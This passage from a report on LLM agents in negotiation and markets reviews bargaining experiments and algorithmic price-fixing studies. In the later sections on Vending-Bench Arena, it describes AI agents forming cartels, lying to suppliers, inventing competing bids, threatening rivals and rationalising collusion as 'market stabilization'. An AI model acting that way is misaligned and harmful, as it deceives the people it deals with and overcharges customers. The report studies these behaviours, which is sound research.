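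Imitation also gave the small models a more even share across cheap and expensive items, including against opponents they hadn't trained with. Weak bargainers in the tournament had done well mainly on expensive items, where the gap between the two limits was wide enough to make up for their mistakes. After imitation, the small models had apparently learned to scale their offers to the item's value rather than only memorizing prices.

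Even the strongest agents in the tournament missed some deals that would have benefited both sides. Perfectly rational traders also sometimes lose a deal by holding out for a better price, so these misses weren't necessarily mistakes. Bergemann and colleagues cite Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite's 1983 proof that no bargaining rules can ensure every worthwhile deal happens when each side's limit is private and nobody subsidizes the trade.

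Training one side to maximize its own profit can add to these losses. When GPT-5.4 was the seller, the GPT-5.4 buyer reached a deal in 91% of negotiations and the trained buyer in 75%. The trained buyer still earned more for its principal, but more of its negotiations left both sides with nothing.

### MERIT: scoring a bargain the way people do

Profit isn't the only thing an agent can learn from. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* proposes a score for buyers that combines three measures:

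MERIT = 1.01 × CS + 0.88 × NP + 1.10 × AR

Consumer surplus (CS) is the buyer's share of the gap between the seller's cost and the most the buyer would pay. Negotiation power (NP) is the reduction the buyer won from the seller's opening price, divided by the gap between the opening price and the cost. The acquisition ratio (AR) is how closely the product matches the one the buyer wanted, which software estimates by comparing text about the two. The highest possible score is about 3.

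The weights come from a survey in which 180 people read pairs of negotiations and chose the better one. MERIT predicted their choices with a score of 0.80, compared with 0.68 for profit alone, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction. People evidently cared about more than the price. For example, an agent that buys the wrong camera at a low price has made a profit by its own calculations, but its owner may be unhappy with the purchase.

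The second measure has a drawback if the goal is to reduce anchoring. Suppose a buyer who values an item at $60 gets it for $56 from a seller whose cost was $40. NP is 0.47 if the seller opened at $70 and 0.73 if the seller opened at $100. The higher opening price raises the MERIT score by 0.23, although the buyer pays the same amount. With the $70 opening, the buyer would have had to bargain the price down by about another $3 to raise the score as much. Training on this score therefore gives an agent extra reward for a discount from an inflated price. Such discounts also misled GPT-4o when it rated its purchases in Takenami and colleagues' experiment.

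The researchers used the score to give agents feedback in the prompt, which leaves the model unchanged, and to fine-tune models with data on people's preferences. They report that both methods made agents better negotiators and raised the share of talks that ended in a deal. But more deals don't show that a buyer has become harder to exploit, because a buyer can close more deals by paying more.

The paper's anchoring test used three Gemini models that are now old, as buyers of a camera. These are the average prices they paid:

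| Buyer | Seller opened at $550 | Seller opened at $520 | Buyer opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $444.60 | $432.10 | $422.60 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | $470.20 | $455.40 | $434.70 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $481.40 | $476.00 | $485.60 |

When the seller opened $30 higher, the buyers paid between $5.40 and $14.80 more. Two of them did best when they made the first offer, but Gemini 1.5 Flash did worst, perhaps because it opened too high. The models had no special training, so the test doesn't show whether feedback reduces the effect of the seller's opening price.

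### A seller trained against trained buyers

*Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, by several of the same researchers as the cologne experiment, reversed the roles by training a seller, also built on Qwen3-30B, to deal with three buyers at once. The buyers were frozen copies of the one Liu and colleagues had already trained. The seller could send seven messages in total and no more than three to any one buyer, so it couldn't bargain fully with everyone. One buyer could afford the list price or slightly more, another 65% to 80% of it, and the third 40% to 55%. The software made all three open at 25% to 30% of the list price, which hid who had the most money.

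In the sample negotiation where the untrained seller dealt with only one buyer, it sold a $34.99 stroller caddy for $19, 25 cents above its cost. The trained seller asked each buyer in turn for $34.99. Two of them barely raised their offers, while the third went from $10.45 to $18 and then to $32.50, which the seller accepted.

The averages show that dealing with only one buyer wasn't the untrained seller's usual problem:

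| Seller | Buyers contacted, out of 3 | Talks that ended in a sale | Sales that went to the richest buyer | Share of the gap between cost and list price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, untrained | 2.39 | 36% | 57% | 5% |
| GPT-5.1, high reasoning | 2.94 | 68% | 38% | 18% |
| Qwen3-30B, trained | 2.47 | 83% | 99.5% | 70% |

The trained seller contacted hardly any more buyers than the untrained one. GPT-5.1 contacted nearly all of them and still usually sold to the wrong one. Talking to several buyers does little for a seller that then accepts the first profitable offer, much as the shopping agents in Magentic Marketplace did. Midway through training, the seller contacted fewer buyers because it was learning to close deals at any price above cost. It began to contact more buyers again only once it was learning to hold out for higher prices.

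The researchers describe the trained seller as probing buyers by asking each one for the list price and watching who responds. A simpler explanation is that a high price alone excludes the poorer buyers. On the stroller caddy, a seller capturing 70% of the gap between cost and list price would charge $30.12, but the middle buyer could pay at most $27.99. A seller that refuses to go much below the list price will therefore sell to the richest buyer or to nobody. All twelve rival sellers were language models, so nobody knows how a short program that repeated the list price would have done.

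The trained seller's lead over GPT-5.1 was smaller in a second test, which had five buyers with budgets anywhere between 40% and 115% of the list price. The trained seller scored 0.54 to GPT-5.1's 0.40, compared with 0.58 to 0.12 in the original market. Buyers could now choose their own opening offers, and the richest buyer made the highest offer 64% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. Rival sellers could therefore often find the richest buyer by following the highest offer.

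This reveals a weakness in the trained buyers. They had learned to open low, but richer buyers still tended to open higher than poorer ones. The frozen seller they trained against dealt with one buyer at a time and couldn't compare buyers, so the habit probably cost them little during training.

### Training both sides

None of these four experiments trained both sides together. The multi-buyer market comes closest to testing a trained agent against an adversary built to beat it, because the seller was trained only against copies of the trained buyer and only to profit from them.

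The buyers did much worse against the trained seller. In the sample deals for the stroller caddy, one trained buyer got 96% of the surplus from the untrained seller, and another got 30% from the trained seller. The two buyers had different budgets, so the deals aren't an exact comparison, but the sellers' averages also differed greatly. In the deals they made, the untrained seller kept an average of 5% of the gap between its cost and the list price, and the trained seller kept 70%.

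Some of that advantage came from the seller being able to choose among three buyers, rather than from any flaw in the buyers. The software also set the buyers' opening offers, though this may not have mattered much. When the same version of the buyer could choose its own opening offer, it offered 31% of the list price on average, close to what the software had set.

Before training, the seller proposed or accepted a price below its cost in 15% of negotiations. After training, it never did so in either test. It had become harder to exploit as well as more profitable, at least against buyers like these. But the buyers were frozen, so they weren't trained to exploit the seller's new habits. The seller repeated its list price so predictably that a buyer trained against it might learn to wait for its last message and then offer slightly more than its cost.

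A cleaner test would freeze the trained buyer and train a new seller against it one to one, then compare that seller's surplus with what an untrained seller gets from the same buyer. Researchers could also rerun the opening-price test on agents before and after training, with the limits fixed. The multi-buyer researchers suggest training buyers and sellers together but don't know whether the two sides would settle into stable behavior or keep finding new ways to exploit each other's habits.

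## Many rounds in the same market: learning, retaliation and price-fixing

Researchers improved the trained agents of 2026 by changing the models themselves. An agent can also learn without changes to its model if it keeps a record of earlier deals and reads it before the next one. A buyer could use such a record to avoid a seller that had cheated it. But sellers could also use their records to learn which rivals answer a price cut with a bigger one, and then stop cutting prices.

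### Whether victims learn from being cheated

Three experiments from 2026 look at repeated dealings in which agents have to decide whom to trust, though there may well be others.

*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) had agents play experts and consumers for 16 rounds. The expert knows more than the consumer about what the consumer needs, as a mechanic does with a car owner. A dishonest expert can do too little work, do unnecessary work, or charge for more than it did. Experts had reputations in one version of the market but not in another.

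Repeated dealing made no meaningful difference to experts' honesty in this experiment, even though it lets customers who feel cheated go elsewhere. The paper's explanation is that consumers didn't punish dishonest experts. Among experts that cared about everyone's total gain, reputation reduced skimped work and overcharging but increased unnecessary work. Unnecessary work is probably the hardest of the three to catch. When a mechanic does it, for example, the car runs afterwards and the bill matches the work done. Some of these experts may also have done extra work to avoid a reputation for leaving problems unfixed.

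Agents in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) did revise their criteria for trust between episodes. They negotiated repeatedly in groups and said they gave the most weight to consistency and willingness to compromise. As the title indicates, though, knowing whom to trust wasn't enough to produce agreement.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) has better evidence that some models can learn from being deceived. An agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, using reports from four "scouts". The scouts were simple scripts, and one lied at a fixed rate. Nobody warned the agent, but the scouts' reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report.

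Newer Claude models were better at discounting the liar. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%. This is a form of learning from repeated contact, without retraining. But the agent could compare the liar with three honest sources, whereas a buyer that deals with a single seller has nothing to check the seller's claims against.

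### Why sellers who meet again may stop competing

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms over 300 periods. Before each decision, an agent could read both firms' prices and its own sales and profits for the last 100 periods, along with notes it had written to itself. It couldn't send messages to its rival, and it didn't know that the rival was also a computer program. Its instructions were to maximize long-run profit and didn't mention cooperating or retaliating.

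When each unit costs $1 to make, a firm that charges p₁ against a rival charging p₂ sells

q₁ = 100 × e^(4(2 − p₁)) / (e^(4(2 − p₁)) + e^(4(2 − p₂)) + 1)

units per period. The formula gives these approximate profits:

| Firm A's price | Firm B's price | A's profit per period | B's profit per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.47 | $1.47 | $22 | $22 |
| $1.92 | $1.92 | $34 | $34 |
| $1.66 | $1.92 | $41 | $20 |

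At $1.47, the competitive price, neither firm could gain by changing its price alone. A single company that owned both firms would charge $1.92.

If the firms met only once, A could cut its price from $1.92 to $1.66 and earn an extra $7. In a repeated market, B can respond by charging $1.47 from then on, which would cost A $12 in every later period. If B does this, the price cut is a mistake for A as long as A values a dollar next period at more than about 40 cents today. Two firms that both understand this can keep their prices at $1.92 without ever discussing it.

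Their customers pay 31% more than they would under competition. This isn't exploitation in the strict sense, because the customers aren't making an error. Both prices are high, so even a perfect comparison wouldn't get them a competitive price.

Fish and colleagues ran the experiment 21 times with each of two prompts. The first included a repeated instruction not to undermine profitability, and the second included a statement that a lower price usually sells more units. Prices ended above the competitive level with both prompts. They were much higher with the first, and profits came close to the most the two firms could have earned together. A manager could easily write either prompt without intending to fix prices.

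Two findings suggest that the agents kept their prices high to avoid retaliation. They tended to lower their prices after a rival's cut and raise them after a rival's increase, and this response faded over several periods. Their notes also mentioned price wars, mostly as something to avoid. High prices alone wouldn't be enough to show this, because the researchers had chosen GPT-4 for its ability to find the best price for a firm with no competitors, and the agents might have priced as if they were alone in the market.

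To test whether the notes mattered, Fish and colleagues restarted the market 3,024 times from early points in the finished runs, each time replacing an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agents then set substantially higher prices. Concern about price wars can therefore raise prices, but it may not have been the main cause of the high prices in the original runs, because only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' original plans mentioned a price war.

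It is also unclear how much the agents learned from the market itself. Older pricing programs needed long training before they reached high prices, but GPT-4 reached them quickly. It may have already learned from its training text that price wars are bad for business. Fish and colleagues say they don't know what in a model's training causes this caution. If the model was cautious from the start, the repeated rounds could have kept prices high just by letting each firm punish the other, without teaching the agents anything.

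### Later experiments on price-fixing

In an August 2026 version of the paper, Fish and colleagues report that GPT-5.2, when set to reason at length, gave similar results to the older GPT-4. Prices also stayed high when the researchers added random noise, made demand differ between the firms, or paired different pricing agents.

*Institutional AI* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which firms with lasting memories chose how much of several goods to produce. The firms divided the market by specializing in different goods, again without communicating. Specialization can be efficient when firms are good at different things, but it can also leave customers with only one real supplier for each product.

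Anthropic put between three and eight agents in a pricing game, each with the same wholesale cost and instructions to maximize its own profit. When the agents could talk privately, one told the others in the first round that a price war "just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had agreed on minimum prices. The agents had not yet experienced a price war in that market, so they can't have learned this from losing money there.

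Anthropic then removed all direct communication. The agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public list of offers, and Anthropic calls this collusion too. Matching prices are weak evidence of collusion on their own, because sellers with identical costs would also match if they competed fully. With a wholesale cost of 10, a shared price of 10.01 would be much better for customers than a shared price of 15. Anthropic doesn't report which of these the agents' prices were closer to.

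Sellers' restraint can also break down. Anthropic had agents play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which they could talk to one another. They all settled on the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same moment, which badly reduced their rewards. Copies of one model tend to act alike, which may help them keep a price agreement but also make them more likely to abandon it together.

Repeated sales could also teach sellers to exploit buyers in the strict sense. *Institutional AI* cites work by Affonso (2026) on sellers and shopping platforms that separately learn to take advantage of AI shoppers' biases. For example, a platform might learn to place an expensive product where AI shoppers are most likely to choose it, while the seller learns how much it can charge there. The platform and seller would not need to agree with each other, and the buyer would lose money because of its own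 error.

### Rival vending machines

Andon Labs, a company that tests how well AI agents run businesses, has documented much more explicit price-fixing. In its Vending-Bench Arena, agents each manage a vending machine at the same location for a simulated year. They buy stock from suppliers, set prices, deal with complaints and can e-mail one another.

The agents have a strong reason to be ruthless. According to *Andon Labs*, an online digest of test results that Anthropic published, they are told in their prompt that only the most profitable agents will continue after the year and the rest will be shut down.

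The website Claude World reports that Claude Opus 4.6 organized a cartel early in 2026, persuading Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3 for water. Opus 4.6 also got a 40% discount from a supplier by claiming to buy more than 500 units a month from it exclusively, though it was buying from others too. The site also says Opus 4.6 exploited GPT-5.2 when GPT-5.2 had run out of stock.

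A high price for emergency stock isn't necessarily exploitation in this report's narrow sense, because a shop with empty shelves has poor alternatives even if it makes no mistakes. The lie to the supplier fits the definition better, because the supplier gave a loyalty discount without checking whether the customer was loyal, and any other buyer could presumably have told it the same lie.

Other agents tried to make their rivals dependent on them. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview turned a competitor into a wholesale customer and then threatened to cut off supply unless it could dictate the competitor's prices. This takes time to set up, so it would never show up in a single negotiation.

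Newer models haven't steadily become more honest. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 joined fewer cartels than earlier Claude models but performed worse. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Fable 5 moved back toward the earlier behavior. It competed with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in five runs and was the only agent to propose fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted some of its proposals, while GPT-5.5 accepted none.

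Because five runs are few, Andon Labs ran 24 more in other business simulations. Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of its 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. Even this difference isn't conclusive, as chance would produce one at least that large about 10% of the time. Fable 5 also sent roughly six times as many e-mails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did, which gave it more chances to propose a deal. But it also tried to coordinate in more than twice as large a share of its e-mails.

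Fable 5's written reasoning shows that it recognized what it was doing. In one run it ruled out price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later considered proposing it as "market stabilization". It also often reasoned that the customers weren't real, so an agent running a real shop might behave better, but we can't assume that an agent will always know whether its customers are real.

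Even so, Fable 5 finished behind both Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) reports Sam Altman's claim that GPT-5.5 had also beaten Opus 4.7 while using clean tactics. Altman runs the company that makes GPT-5.5, but Andon Labs' report that GPT-5.5 refused every invitation to join a cartel supports part of his claim.

### Broken truces

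In a later contest between GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, a cartel quickly fell apart, according to a TechCrunch account quoted by Reece (2026). All three agents were buying drinks for $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that none of them sell below $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol lowered its own price to $2.14.

Suppose 90 customers a day buy from whichever machine is cheapest and split evenly if the prices are equal. If all three agents charge $2.15, each sells 30 bottles and makes $19.50. If Sol drops its price to $2.14, it sells all 90 and makes $57.60, and its rivals make nothing. The contest's rules make undercutting even more tempting, because the agents' survival depends on their rank, and a price agreement that everyone keeps raises all three profits without improving anyone's rank.

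A betrayal like this saves customers only a cent, and they still pay 43% more than the wholesale price. They gain more only if the other sellers retaliate and the price keeps falling, which the agents in Fish and colleagues' experiment were trying to avoid.

Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, Sol two and Kimi K3 one, according to Andon Labs' count as reported by the Japanese site TechFeed. In one case, Opus 5 abandoned a truce with Kimi K3 and didn't tell it for a week, during which both of Kimi K3's rivals undercut it. Opus 5 also started a wholesale business and offered rivals bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices. TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 invented competing bids when negotiating with suppliers.

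Rivals don't seem to have reliably learned to avoid Opus 5, since it could break 11 agreements only if others kept making deals with it or stayed in deals it had already broken. But if the count combines several separate runs, some of the victims were fresh copies with no memory of the earlier betrayals. A better measure would be whether an agent refused the next truce after a rival broke one, and whether it checked that rival's prices sooner.

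TechFeed also points out an apparent conflict with Anthropic's own safety tests, which had found less deception in Opus 5 than in other recent models. Both findings could be right, because a model that rarely lies in the standard audits Anthropic used could still lie often when competing to stay in business.

### What happened when agents knew one another's limits

Agents can use what they know about a rival to fix prices or break a truce, so the amount of information a market reveals matters a lot. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) gave ten recent models different amounts of information about the other side and measured the agents' total gains.

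In their double auctions, three buyers and three sellers, all running on the same model, each submitted one price at the same time. The software paired the highest bid with the lowest asking price, then the next highest with the next lowest, and stopped at the first pair whose bid was below the asking price. Each earlier pair traded at the midpoint of its two prices.

Every agent knew its own limit. In one version it also learned how the buyers ranked by value and the sellers by cost, and in another it learned everyone's exact values and costs. These are some of the shares of the possible gains that agents achieved:

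| Model | Rankings only | Exact values and costs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |

Of the ten models, all but Gemini 3.7 Flash did worse with exact information. The software still paired the right buyers with the right sellers. If every profitable pair had traded, the agents would have achieved more than 99% of the possible gains. The losses came from bids that were too low and asking prices that were too high. With exact information, sellers running on every model set asking prices further above their costs, and buyers on all but Gemini 3.7 Flash bid further below their values.

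For example, suppose a buyer values an item at $90 and the seller's cost is $40. Without exact information, the buyer might bid $75 and the seller might ask $55, so they trade at $65 and each gains $25. If the seller knows that the buyer could pay $90, it may ask for $80. If the buyer knows that the seller could accept $50, it may bid exactly that. Each is now trying to get 80% of the surplus, and they don't trade at all. In general, if the seller demands a share s of the surplus and the buyer a share b, they can trade only when

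s + b ≤ 1

Exact information reduced the number of trades most consistently where the surplus was large. In markets where even the least valuable worthwhile trade offered a large gain, nine models made fewer trades and Sonnet 5 made the same number. Where that gain was small, several models made more trades. Agents that don't know the surplus might each aim for a $5 profit on any trade, which rules out a trade worth $8 in total but not one worth $50. Agents that know the surplus can ask for less than $5 on the $8 trade and far more than $5 on the $50 trade.

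No agent gained from these failed trades, so they weren't exploitation. But when Erdogan and colleagues gave only one side exact information, that side took a larger share of the gains with all four models they tested. This fits the earlier experiments in which buyers revealed their budgets and got worse deals as a result.

Knowing the other side's limit also made a big difference to bargaining over a single item. When GPT-5.1 agents could exchange only one offer and one response, sellers that made the offer got 97.3% of the surplus, and sellers that responded got 0.4%. If the seller's limit is $40 and the buyer's is $60, those shares mean prices of $59.46 and $40.08. With six messages, the sellers' shares were 74.5% and 32.6%, but Grok 4.7 sellers that made the first offer still got 98.7%.

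Exact information sometimes protected agents too. Sonnet 5 tried to accept deals worse than no deal in 8.9% of its bargaining sessions when it knew only its own limit, and never when it knew both sides' limits. In trades involving ten kinds of goods, exact information helped agents running on all ten models find better exchanges. Hiding information therefore isn't always best, even if the only aim is to maximize total gains.

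The agents in these auctions couldn't learn from their failures, because each auction took place once and every agent submitted a single price that it couldn't revise. The 64.1% for Opus 5.5 therefore measures how agents act with no experience of one another. They might do better if they could play again. For example, a seller that missed a sale by asking for $80 could ask for $70 in the next round.

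Sellers might also use the extra rounds to learn to hold out together, especially if they could see one another's prices. To find out, researchers could run the same auction for 20 rounds and show the agents all the prices after each round. If the sellers lowered their asking prices until most of the worthwhile trades happened, the agents would have learned to compromise. If only the buyers conceded, trade would recover just as well, but the sellers would keep nearly all of the gains.
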